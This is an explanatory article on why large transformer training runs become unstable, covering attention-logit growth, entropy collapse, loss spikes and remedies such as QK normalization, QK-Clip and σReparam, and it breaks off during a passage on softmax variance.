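# Internal activation diagnostics and the fixes that keep large-model training stable

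## What goes on inside a transformer during training, and how do large runs fail?

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural-network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017). Training one means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until the network predicts text well. The largest models train for hundreds of thousands of steps on an expensive cluster, and some runs break down when the prediction error, which should fall, jumps or starts to climb. Engineers can see from the error that a run is failing, but to explain why, researchers have measured quantities inside the network, called internal diagnostics. Several of the design changes that keep large runs stable today followed from such measurements. Engineers compute these diagnostics during training from the model's activations (the values that flow through the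 network), attention weights, parameters or gradients, whereas the training error and benchmark scores measure only its output.

### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which had 512 numbers in the 2017 model and has several thousand in most large models now. This vector is the token's hidden state, and it passes through a stack of blocks. In most major models, attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward blocks, which work on each token separately (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, has 64 blocks in all.

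Each block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum of the updates from earlier blocks. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Whatever block 4 adds is still there at block 60 unless some block in between adds the opposite.

Ahead of each block, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length. RMSNorm, the usual version, divides a vector of d numbers by its length and multiplies the result by √d. Engineers call the arrangement pre-norm:

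new hidden state = hidden state + block(RMSNorm(hidden state))

Vaswani and colleagues normalized after adding each block's output to the residual stream, which resets the stream's size at every block. Pre-norm normalizes only the copy that each block reads, so each block gets an input of standard size, but the stream can keep growing. For a few tokens, a few coordinates of the stream can hold values thousands of times the typical size through most of the network. Researchers call these massive activations.

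### Attention logits and attention entropy

An attention block lets each token draw on the tokens before it. From every normalized hidden state the block computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the state with its own learned matrix. Where the query of one token matches the key of another, a large share of that other token's value flows into the result. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

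Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d here is the length of one query or key. The entry of QKᵀ / √d for tokens i and j is called an attention logit. It is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives positive attention weights that add up to one. The output for token i is the average of the values, weighted by the attention weights in row i. A block runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

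The division by √d was already a stability measure. If the d entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting large logits would make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1, but only under those assumptions. Queries and keys can grow longer during training, which makes the logits grow despite the division. QK normalization limits this growth by rescaling queries and keys before the dot product.

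A small example gives a feel for the softmax. Logits of 0, 1 and 2 produce weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Multiply the same logits by ten and the last token takes 99.995% of the weight. Attention entropy puts a number on this difference. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, defined it for row i of the weight matrix A as

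Ent(Aᵢ) = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

Attention entropy is zero when one token receives all the weight and log T when the weight is spread evenly over T tokens. In the example, it drops from 0.83, out of a possible 1.10, to about 0.0005. A head that looks up one particular earlier word should have low entropy, but Zhai and colleagues at Apple worried about the average over all heads, tokens and examples falling towards zero.

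### Loss, gradients and Adam

After the last block, one more normalization and a final matrix turn the hidden state into the output logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. Like attention logits, these go into a softmax, which here gives each candidate next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token.

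The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Each training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. If the rate is too high, the step overshoots. For a single parameter x with loss ax²/2, a bowl whose steepness is a, the gradient is ax, so a step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηa)x. Once ηa exceeds 2, every step lands farther from the bottom than the last. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a two-parameter version with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, where the steepness across a curved valley is w₁² + w₂². Because the steepness varies along the valley floor, a learning rate that is stable at one point can be unstable at another. This is one way to picture how a run can fail after training smoothly for a long time.

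Engineers therefore start with a warm-up, in which they raise the learning rate gradually. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, has 375 billion parameters. Its engineers raised the learning rate over the first 4,500 steps, then held it at its peak for 450,000 steps of about 33.5 million tokens each, apart from a short second warm-up when they changed the data. They also used weight decay, which counters steady growth by shrinking every parameter by a small fraction at each step.

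Few large runs follow the raw gradient. The common choice is Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or its variant AdamW, which handles weight decay separately. For every parameter Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows the effect on a narrow bowl: Adam shortens the steps of parameters whose gradients are consistently large and lengthens those of parameters whose gradients are small. No step goes much beyond the learning rate in normal conditions. The scaling depends on memory, however, and if a gradient suddenly jumps, √v lags behind and the step can come out too large. Adam also scales each coordinate on its own, so a rotation of the axes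 would change its path, while plain gradient descent would take the same path as before.

### Loss spikes and slow divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss, often followed by recovery. To count spikes, the *K2-Horizon* engineers reused a threshold from *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025). They track the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, estimate the usual scatter around it, and flag any step whose loss is more than five units of scatter above the median. An episode lasts until the loss stays within two units of the median for three steps. By this count, the 375-billion-parameter run had 376 episodes. Of these, 154 were on the path that led to the final model, and 222 were on branches that the engineers discarded when they went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

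Most of these episodes were short, and half of those in the first phase of the run lasted four steps or fewer. A few were serious. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, far worse than the 11.5 that a uniform guess over 100,000 tokens would give. The engineers resumed from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the problem recurred near step 200,520. The engineers restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before they went back to an earlier one and the run recovered. Repeated failure from one saved state suggests that the state was already bad. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) similarly found that in small models, skipping the batch that triggered a spike and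 restoring the optimizer's memory only postponed the next spike.

Loss spikes vary in how much harm they do. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model of biological sequences and structures, the loss recovered within a few steps without intervention, and error on held-out data was essentially the same before and after. The K2-V2 engineers rolled back only for wide spikes, because they had seen those sometimes hurt performance on later tasks. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss of the chemistry models jumped and stayed high, and without intervention a run would continue but never converge. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists overshooting in a steep valley of the loss surface as one of several possible causes of spikes in large runs, but does not settle on one.

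In slow divergence, the loss drifts upward without recovering, and the rise can't be traced to a single step. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, distinguished slow divergence from fast spikes and studied the former. Chen and colleagues examined late cases, which they call "time-bomb spikes" although the loss climbs steadily. They trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the usual number for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical loss until most of the compute had been used, when the run with the higher rate stopped improving and got steadily worse.

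Failures of either kind take a lot of compute to study when they appear only in large models, because establishing a cause requires repeating the run with one thing changed. Wortsman and colleagues noted that teams had met instabilities at scale that did not appear in smaller models with the same settings, and that the resources needed to reproduce them had held back investigation. The deepest rollback on the K2-Horizon flagship rewound 4,217 steps, or roughly 140 billion tokens, which is more than Chen and colleagues used for an entire training run on a far smaller model. A team in the middle of such a large run mostly wants to resume training, so it reverts to an older checkpoint, skips some data or lowers the learning rate. Chen and colleagues point out that these remedies leave the underlying cause in place. Wortsman and colleagues instead reproduced the same instabilities in small models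 by training them at high learning rates.

Model size alone does not explain instability, though. The K2-Horizon engineers rolled back their 7-billion-parameter model about four times per 100,000 steps, but their 32-billion-parameter model at most 1.2 times. Depth seemed to matter in the chemistry models, since spikes never occurred in networks with fewer than ten layers.

### What teams log

| Quantity | What engineers compute | What it can show |
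|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit | The maximum query–key score in a layer | A softmax close to putting all its weight on one token |
| Attention entropy | The formula above, averaged over heads, tokens and examples | Attention collapsing across the model |
| Activation norm | The length of the hidden state, or its largest coordinates, at each block | A swelling residual stream, or extreme values that low-precision arithmetic handles badly |
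| Gradient norm | The length of the gradient, usually before clipping | A sudden steepening of the loss, or gradients too weak to train a layer |
| Update norm | The length of the step after Adam's scaling | Steps that are too large, or so small that learning stalls |

Some teams also track the norms of the parameters and output logits. The evidence for these signals is uneven. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every run whose largest attention logit passed 10,000 diverged. Zhai and colleagues saw attention entropy dip sharply in an image model when the loss oscillated. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

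Activation and gradient norms are best read together. In a pre-norm network, the gradient that comes back through the final normalization is inversely proportional to the size of the vector that went in, so a growing residual stream shrinks the gradients of the whole network. Wortsman and colleagues found gradients in their largest models shrinking to around 10⁻⁸, the default value of Adam's ε. At that size ε is no longer negligible in Adam's formula, and the updates shrink too. The gradient norm alone would not show that the updates are shrinking, because Adam normally cancels the scale of the gradient.

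The gradient norm was a poor early warning of spikes on the 375-billion-parameter run. The *K2-Horizon* engineers modelled the chance of a spike at each step and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before onset, when a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm nearly doubled the odds of a spike. They suspect that this rise is already part of the spike. Their automatic monitor uses only the loss and triggers a rollback when the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 on at least one of them.

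The other norms also need interpretation. The *K2-V2* engineers saw the parameter norm stop changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, interpreted this as stalled learning, and chose to end pre-training at a higher learning rate. Chen and colleagues saw the output-logit norm grow in runs that later diverged, but it also grew in a run with 32-bit arithmetic that stayed stable. Engineers can use a rising norm to decide where to look, but they need experiments to determine whether it matters.

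Research on extreme activations and lopsided attention already has practical uses. Sun and colleagues write that both are relevant to quantization (running a model with fewer bits per number), pruning and long-context inference. It is an open question whether internal monitoring is also an underrated source of spillover, meaning gains in general model capability from research that aimed to understand models or make them safe. Stable training would be a large spillover if the people who traced these failures were doing that kind of research, and if engineers would not soon have found the same fixes by trial and error. The answer depends partly on a dispute over whether watching activation statistics counts as interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs.

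## Why do attention logits grow, and what does QK normalization do about it?

Attention logits can outgrow the fixed division by √d because the weights keep changing throughout training. For a head with query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the attention logit between tokens i and j is

logit = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

where x is the normalized hidden state. Pre-norm holds x at a standard length, so a logit can grow in only two ways: the query and key turn towards each other, or the matrices stretch x into longer vectors. Length has no upper limit, and it counts twice. If both matrices become c times larger, every logit becomes c² times larger.

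### From longer queries to vanishing gradients

Suppose a query has logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 with four keys. The softmax gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the attention entropy is about 1.05 nats (natural-log units) out of a possible 1.39. If training then doubles the lengths of the query and all four keys without changing their directions, the logits quadruple to 8, 4, 0 and 0. The first key now takes 98% of the weight, and the entropy falls to about 0.10 nats. The keys still rank in the same order, but the head now mostly copies the first key's value instead of averaging over all four.

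Such a head also learns more slowly. The derivative of a token's attention weight A with respect to its logit is A(1 − A). For the first key, this derivative is 0.24 before the doubling and 0.018 after it, 13 times smaller. Tripling the original lengths would multiply the logits by nine and cut the derivative to 0.00012, about 1,900 times smaller than its original value. The chain rule also multiplies the query's gradient by the longer key vectors, but that factor only doubles or triples, while the derivative falls exponentially. The head therefore gets almost no gradient signal about whether another key would have been better.

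Gradients can still be large where two keys have nearly equal logits, because A(1 − A) stays near its maximum of 0.25 and the longer key vectors make the gradient larger than before. At such a tie, a small parameter update could also change which token the head attends to. If two keys share a logit of 50,000, making one of them 0.1% longer raises its logit by 50, which moves practically all of the attention weight to that key.

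Softmax weights never quite reach 0 or 1, so when a head lowers the loss by favouring one token, longer queries and keys lower it slightly further, however long they already are. Training therefore keeps lengthening them. Adam sustains the growth because it scales even a weak, steady gradient into a step of nearly full size. Weight decay counteracts this but may be too weak to balance the growth.

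Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, suspect that a feedback loop adds to this. Their models are transformers that predict missing labels in a table by attending to the rows that have labels. When a head spreads its attention over many rows, the value vectors partly cancel in the average, so the output vector is short. When the head concentrates on a few rows, the output is longer, and a pre-norm block adds it to the residual stream without rescaling. If the larger contribution lowers the loss, training increases the logits further. Normalizing the attention output before adding it to the stream stabilized their runs, which fits this hypothesis, but they dropped the remedy because it lowered accuracy in short tests.

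### The failure at 8 billion parameters

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. At the start of 2023, the largest one that used all of its parameters on every image had about 4 billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google Research built a larger one after early training failures. With the standard recipe and a learning rate of 0.001, models of around 8 billion parameters trained normally at first, but within 2,000 steps the loss stopped falling and climbed steadily, a case of slow divergence.

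The team recorded the attention logits of an 8-billion-parameter model during training and saw them grow quickly to more than 50,000. The attention weights became almost one-hot, with nearly all the weight on one token and entropy close to zero. The loss and gradients then became unstable.

Earlier work on vision transformers had avoided the problem by lowering the learning rate as models grew, from 0.001 to 0.0004 for one of the larger sizes. That slows the growth of the logits, and it slows the rest of the learning too. Djolonga and colleagues instead took a remedy from a manuscript that had not yet appeared, *Intriguing Properties of Transformer Training Instabilities* by Justin Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Jeremy Cohen. Gilmer was also a co-author of the vision paper. The remedy applies LayerNorm, a normalization step written LN below, to the queries and keys:

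attention weights = softmax(LN(XW_Q) LN(XW_K)ᵀ / √d)

Here the rows of X are the hidden states. The usual LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. The vision team left out the mean subtraction and the offset, which makes their version nearly the same as RMSNorm.

With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged. The team then trained the 22-billion-parameter model for 177,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001, the rate at which the smaller model had failed.

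The comparison at 8 billion parameters is good evidence that normalizing queries and keys prevents this failure. It is weaker evidence for each causal step between the logits and the loss, because the normalization limits the logits, keeps the entropy up and changes how the weights respond to gradients at the same time. Zhai and colleagues had earlier studied a similar failure in terms of attention entropy, and their fix was to rescale the weight matrices themselves.

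Djolonga and colleagues also retrained a series of smaller vision models with and without the normalization. The normalized models did better, and the gap widened with size. The team thinks the likely reason is the learning rate, which stayed at 0.001 for the normalized models but was lower for the others at larger sizes. The normalized models apparently also ran at reduced precision. With both of these differences, the experiment can't isolate the effect of normalization on accuracy.

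### What normalization changes

Once a query and a key both have length √d, their dot product is d times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by √d leaves

logit = √d × cos(angle)

After QK normalization, the logit depends only on the angle between the query and key, no longer on their lengths. In the 22-billion-parameter vision model, each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions, so before any learned gain, its logits can't exceed √128, or about 11.3. In the failed run, they exceeded 50,000.

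Normalization also means that multiplying W_Q by any positive number leaves every attention weight unchanged, so the gradient has no component that scales the whole matrix up or down. Adam's steps can still make the matrix larger, but a step of the same size then turns it through a smaller angle, which resembles lowering its learning rate.

QK normalization limits how sharply a head can focus. With queries and keys of 64 numbers, the largest possible logit is 8. A key that matches the query perfectly gets 97% of the weight among 99 unrelated keys with logits of 0, but only 23% among 9,999 such keys. Most versions therefore include an adjustable scale.

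*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique with one such scale, more than two years before the vision paper. The method scaled every query and key to length 1, then multiplied their cosine by one learned number instead of dividing by √d. Henry and colleagues were also concerned that the softmax saturates too easily, but they were trying to improve machine translation with modest models for language pairs with little training text, not to fix a failing large run. Djolonga and colleagues credit the method to Gilmer's group and do not cite the translation paper, so it may have played no direct part in their fix.

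### Gains, caps and clips

| Variant | What happens to the logit | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization per head, no gain | √d × cosine | √d |
| Normalization across all H heads together | Each head's share of the common length varies | H × √d |
| Normalization with a learned scale g | g × cosine | g, which training can raise |
| Soft cap c | c × tanh(logit / c) | c |
| QK-Clip with threshold τ | Unchanged, but training shrinks the weights of a head that exceeds τ | About τ on the data measured |

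The first two rows differ in when the normalization happens. A block usually computes the queries of all its heads as one long vector and then splits it by head. Normalizing after the split limits each head separately, while normalizing before it limits only the total length, so one head can account for most of it. With 16 heads of 64 numbers each, normalizing before the split raises the limit on a single head's logits from 8 to 128. That is still far below the values in the failed vision run, and it lets heads differ in how sharply they attend.

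Soft capping limits the size of each logit with a tanh function, without changing the queries and keys. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) used a cap of 50 on attention logits, so a logit of 8 barely changes, to 7.9, while a logit of 100 becomes 48. The cap bounds the input to the softmax, but the weights that produce the logits can keep growing. The slope of tanh also approaches zero for large logits, so the cap adds another source of vanishing gradients.

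Moonshot AI used QK-Clip to train Kimi K2, an open model from 2025. The method leaves the attention formula unchanged and rescales the weights between training steps. If a head's largest logit S exceeds the threshold τ, QK-Clip brings it back to τ by multiplying either that head's query matrix by τ/S or both its query and key matrices by √(τ/S). *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) gives Kimi K2's threshold as 100. QK-Clip is the only variant that requires measuring attention logits during training, because the measurement triggers the correction.

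Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that replaces each gradient matrix with a nearly orthogonal one, so that the step is about equally large in every direction the gradient covers. Growing logits can destabilize training with Muon, which Das and colleagues give as the motivation for QK-Clip. The problem may depend on scale. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model with Muon and found that its logits stayed stable. They contrast this with the "logit explosion" that another team observed in large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks.

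Wang and colleagues also asked which parts of the network benefit from Muon. In one version of their model, using Adam everywhere gave a validation loss of 3.88, and using Muon everywhere gave 3.51. Using Adam for the query and key matrices and Muon for the other attention and feed-forward matrices gave 3.53, achieving about 95% of the improvement. At that size, a team could use Adam for queries and keys with little increase in loss. It is unclear whether this would also prevent logit growth in a large model, since the vision models diverged under Adam.

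### Learned gains can bring the growth back

A learned scale lets heads attend sharply again, but training can then raise the logits by increasing the scale. Qu and colleagues ran into this while building Kumo Tabular, which comes in sizes of 27, 61 and 214 million parameters. They started from the earlier TabICLv2 design, which multiplies attention logits by the logarithm of the number of keys. This helps with long tables, where a row with a fixed logit gets a smaller share of attention as more rows are added. If the multiplier is s × log n, where n is the number of keys and s is a learned coefficient, a logit z contributes n raised to the power sz to the softmax. When sz is above 1, the matching row can outweigh n unrelated rows however long the table gets.

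In longer runs and larger models, the learned scales grew excessively. Qu and colleagues compare two runs that failed in different ways, the first without QK normalization. As a proxy for logit scale in that run, they multiplied the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, which measure the most each matrix can stretch a vector. The proxy grew, and then gradient norm and training loss jumped abruptly.

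The second run had QK normalization with learned gains on the queries and keys, plus a separate learned scale for each coordinate of the query. These factors multiply, so if three of them each grow by half, the logits more than triple. In the first layer of the part of the network that compares rows, the factors kept growing while the training loss stayed almost flat, so you couldn't see the problem from the loss alone. The gradient norm rose only later.

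The released models have QK normalization without learned gains. Each head keeps a single coefficient for the length-dependent scale, and weight decay pulls that coefficient towards zero. Runs with this combination were stable. In a separate test, adding QK normalization, a simpler length-dependent scale and weight decay allowed training in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The team had trained the older design in 32 bits because of the instabilities. Training time for 100,000 steps fell from 6.95 to 5.08 hours. The team made these changes together, so the test does not separate the effect of the normalization from that of the weight decay.

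Some growth remained even then. In models that predict numbers rather than categories, the average coefficient in one layer grew about 30 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision and a smaller range. Predictions got worse, so Qu and colleagues trained the first stage of those models in FP16.

### A large logit in a healthy model

A logit threshold that suits one model can be wrong for another. Das and colleagues ran 24 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model from Alibaba, and recorded the largest logit in each head. The highest was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 of the model's 784 heads exceeded Kimi K2's threshold of 100. Das and colleagues identify these as attention-sink heads, which put much of their weight on a particular token whatever it means, and they attribute the large values to the constant bias vectors that Qwen2.5 adds to queries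 and keys. Clipping at 100 would rescale these heads, which they describe as "large by design".

Such heads can be harmless because the softmax responds only to differences between logits. If a sink leads the other tokens by a wide margin, a small change in the weights won't remove that lead, though it could break the tie in the earlier example. The logits in Qwen2.5 were also stable. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned the model with three optimizers, including AdamW, the largest logit stayed within 1% of its starting value each time. These runs lasted at most 252 steps, at learning rates no higher than 0.00005, so they don't show that a model could safely reach such large logits early in pre-training.

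The dangerous level varies between models. The small models of Wortsman and colleagues diverged when logits exceeded 10,000, and the failing vision model's logits went past 50,000. The growth of a head's logits relative to their earlier values therefore seems more informative than their absolute size. Das and colleagues likewise used a relative threshold when they tested clipping, setting it for each head at 1.1 times its largest logit in the first ten steps.

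Clipping had mixed results in those tests. With a version of Muon that keeps no running average of gradients, it raised accuracy on a tool-use task from 69.1% to 73.2%. The logits barely grew in this setting, so the gain probably has little to do with preventing divergence. With the optimizer that Das and colleagues propose, clipping lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 66.0%. That optimizer trains a student model against a teacher, a running average of the student's past weights, and uses the difference between the two as a record of recent updates. Shrinking one head of the student by 10% created a difference equal to 1.9% of the matrix's size, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% from ordinary learning. The optimizer then kept shrinking the clipped head for more than 200 steps. Applying the same clip to the teacher raised accuracy only to 67.3%.

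### Which models use it

QK normalization spread well beyond vision. In 2025, the open language models Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) and GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) all used it. Qwen3 normalizes each head separately, and its designers also removed the query and key biases that Das and colleagues connect with the huge logits in Qwen2.5. Gemma 3 uses QK normalization instead of Gemma 2's soft cap. The developers of Marin 32B, another open model, added it partway through a troubled training run. Kumo Tabular, from 2026, uses it without gains.

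Not all models use QK normalization. GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller version of GLM-4.5, omits it, and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, used QK-Clip instead.

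## Does falling attention entropy cause instability or only signal it?

The success of QK normalization doesn't show whether low entropy is itself harmful, because the method also limits the logits. Zhai and colleagues coined the term "entropy collapse" for attention entropy falling towards zero, and they found it alongside unstable training across several tasks. They left open whether the collapse causes the instability, and later researchers have offered competing explanations.

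### Low entropy in failing runs

Zhai and colleagues tracked the entropy of attention heads during training on image classification, self-supervised image learning, machine translation, speech recognition and language modelling. The architectures ranged from vision transformers to encoder-decoder translation models.

The translation runs are the most informative because they separate entropy collapse from another common failure, vanishing gradients. The team trained English–German models with equally deep encoders and decoders, using three random seeds per size. With 18 layers on each side, one of the three runs diverged after its entropy collapsed, though its gradients had not vanished. With 50 layers on each side, all three runs failed, with both entropy collapse and vanishing gradients. DeepNorm prevents vanishing gradients by rescaling the residual connections, and the 50-layer models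 trained normally with it. At 100 layers, two of three DeepNorm runs still failed, with entropy collapse but no serious loss of gradient.

The pattern was similar in speech recognition. A 36-layer model trained stably at a learning rate of 0.5, but at a rate of 1 with the same warm-up, its attention entropy collapsed and its loss grew.

Instability doesn't always come with entropy collapse. In SimCLR, which trains an image model to match two altered copies of the same picture, Zhai and colleagues saw one kind of instability that began with very large gradients in the early layers and another that came with entropy collapse. Freezing the layer that embeds the image patches prevented the gradient problem, but entropy could still collapse.

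### σReparam and the bound behind it

The team's remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W by

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) × W

where σ(W) is the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. At each training step, the method

1. estimates σ(W) by multiplying a stored vector by W and then by its transpose, rescaling it to length 1 each time;
2. divides W by the estimate, which gives a matrix that stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1;
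3. multiplies the result by γ, so that γ alone sets the largest stretch.

After training, engineers compute Ŵ once and store it, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

σReparam uses a separate γ because Adam moves every entry of a matrix by roughly the learning rate, whatever the matrix's size. A w × w matrix whose entries all have size 1 has a spectral norm of at least √w, so the same learning rate can increase the spectral norm of a wide matrix much faster than that of a narrow one. In σReparam, the spectral norm changes only through γ, which Adam moves by about the same amount in every layer. Learning γ also matters for accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues fixed it at 1, an image classifier reached 69.8% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, compared with 81.9% when γ was learned.

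They motivated the method with a lower bound on entropy. Let T be the number of tokens and let s be the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ multiplied by that of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the hidden states. Then

Ent(Aᵢ) ≥ log(1 + (T − 1)b) + s√(T(T − 1)) b / (1 + (T − 1)b), with b = exp(−s√(T/(T − 1)))

The proof treats s as a limit on the norm of a row of logits. The lowest-entropy row within that limit has one high logit and all the others equal. With 100 tokens, the largest possible entropy is 4.61 nats, and the lower bound is 2.48 when s is 5, 0.047 when s is 10 and about 0.000004 when s is 20.

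The theorem sets a lower bound on entropy but doesn't imply that entropy will reach it. The bound is also very loose for ordinary transformers. If every hidden state has length √d, the spectral norm of XXᵀ is at least d. For d = 768 and a query–key product with a spectral norm of 1, the bound is practically zero, even after the usual division by √d. The theorem gives a reason to keep spectral norms small, but it can't explain why one run collapses and another doesn't.

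σReparam made training much more robust. Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up on a vision transformer, and seven diverged. With σReparam and no LayerNorm, all eight converged, to an average accuracy of 81.4%. A recipe that also dropped warm-up, weight decay and the adaptive optimizer reached 81.9% in 250 epochs (passes through the data), while a standard recipe reached 82.1% in 300. In translation, all three 100-layer DeepNorm runs finished with σReparam, compared with only one without it. The three runs averaged 28.0 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on the test set, below the 29.2 of the one run that finished without σReparam. σReparam lengthened a training step for an 18-layer translation model from 1,700 to 2,200 milliseconds but did not slow the training of speech models.

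These gains don't show whether falling entropy causes instability or only signals it, because σReparam changes how every linear layer learns. Besides keeping entropy up, it keeps logits smaller and probably keeps the loss surface flatter.

### Forcing entropy down

Zhai and colleagues ran a more direct test on a vision transformer that was training stably. They divided all attention logits by a temperature, normally 1, and suddenly lowered it to 0.1 at a chosen epoch, making every logit ten times larger. They also measured sharpness, the steepness of the loss surface in its steepest direction. Optimizer steps overshoot once sharpness passes a threshold, which they put at 38 divided by the learning rate for AdamW.

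Lowering the temperature at epoch 10, during warm-up, caused entropy in the first block to fall sharply, sharpness to rise above the threshold and training to become unstable. At epoch 50, the same change lowered entropy less and sharpness stayed below the threshold. The model recovered, although it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run. At epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 caused the collapse, while those between 0.16 and 1 caused a moderate dip followed by recovery.

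Any sudden change to a trained network might destabilize it, so the team also raised the temperature to 100. Entropy rose and accuracy dropped, but sharpness stayed below the threshold and the model recovered, so a sudden change alone is not enough to cause instability.

This supports an explanation based on sharpness. Larger query and key matrices make the attention weights respond more strongly to small parameter changes, so the loss surface gets sharper and a learning rate that used to be safe becomes too high. Entropy falls in the process. Sharpness also separated the runs that failed from those that recovered, while entropy dropped to some degree in both. But lowering the temperature both increases the logits and reduces the entropy, so the experiment can't show which of the two raised the sharpness. In their conclusion, Zhai and colleagues still described the causal relationship as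 unclear.

### Low entropy without a crash

Near-zero attention entropy does not always destabilize training. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes some vision transformers that trained normally even though each token attended almost only to itself. The entropy was close to zero, but the layer still passed on every token's value, much like a plain linear layer. The paper calls this benign collapse. In malignant collapse, the attention matrix is both sparse and low-rank, which means that many tokens attend to the same few others and end up with nearly the same output. Models with this pattern usually crashed.

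Qi and colleagues trace the malignant version to the matrix W_QᵀW_K, which determines the logits. They measure how much of its total squared singular values belongs to the largest few. In a healthy model, all 64 directions available to a head carried some of the total. In a crashed one, fewer than ten carried nearly all of it. They propose a feedback loop:

- Hidden states that resemble each other produce gradients that point in only a few directions.
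- Those gradients strengthen the same few directions of W_QᵀW_K.
- Attention then concentrates on a few tokens, which makes the hidden states in the next layer more alike.

The measurements fit this explanation, but its proof is weak. It assumes that the softmax doesn't raise the rank of the logit matrix much, which isn't true in general. For example, the tokens' hidden states could lie at different points on a circle, with each logit a large multiple of the cosine of the angle between two of them. The logit matrix would then have rank 2, yet each token would attend almost only to itself, which is the benign case. Zhai and colleagues wrote that the attention matrix stays high-rank in entropy collapse, but Qi and colleagues saw the opposite in their crashed models.

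The size of W_QᵀW_K is no better as a universal warning sign. Its largest singular value levelled off at about 16,000 in a vision transformer that trained well, but reached several hundred thousand in one that failed. In a small GPT model, a healthy value was about 60, and a failing run reached 20,000, which is close to the normal value for the vision model.

Qi and colleagues prevented the crash by changing the optimizer. Their AdamW2 reduces the learning rate whenever a step's spectral norm would exceed a small fraction, such as 0.5%, of the weight matrix's spectral norm. Without warm-up, models trained with AdamW crashed, but the same models trained with AdamW2 matched AdamW with warm-up, reaching 80.6% accuracy against 80.2% on a base-size vision transformer and a loss of 2.840 against 2.848 on a small GPT model. But limiting how fast weights can grow would help under any of the explanations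 here, so the result doesn't show that the concentration of singular values causes the crash.

### Softmax and the spread of logits

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, attribute the collapse to the softmax function. Variance among the logits in a row lowers entropy, whereas large but equal logits still give uniform attention. Hong and Lee prove that for logits drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², expected entropy always falls as σ² rises. With 200 keys, where the maximum entropy is 5.3 nats, they measured an entropy of 4.9 nats at a standard deviation of 1, 2.3 at 4 and 0.012 at 8.

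They compared softmax with kernel attention, which applies a simple function to the queries and keys, takes the dot products of the results, and divides each one by the total for its query. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, doubling the length of a query or of all the keys doubles both the dot products and their total, so the attention weights and their entropy stay the same.

Hong and Lee then tested several variants in a tiny model made only of five attention layers, with three-dimensional hidden states. They trained each variant at learning rates from 0.00001 to 10 and averaged the gap between the final loss and the lowest achievable loss.

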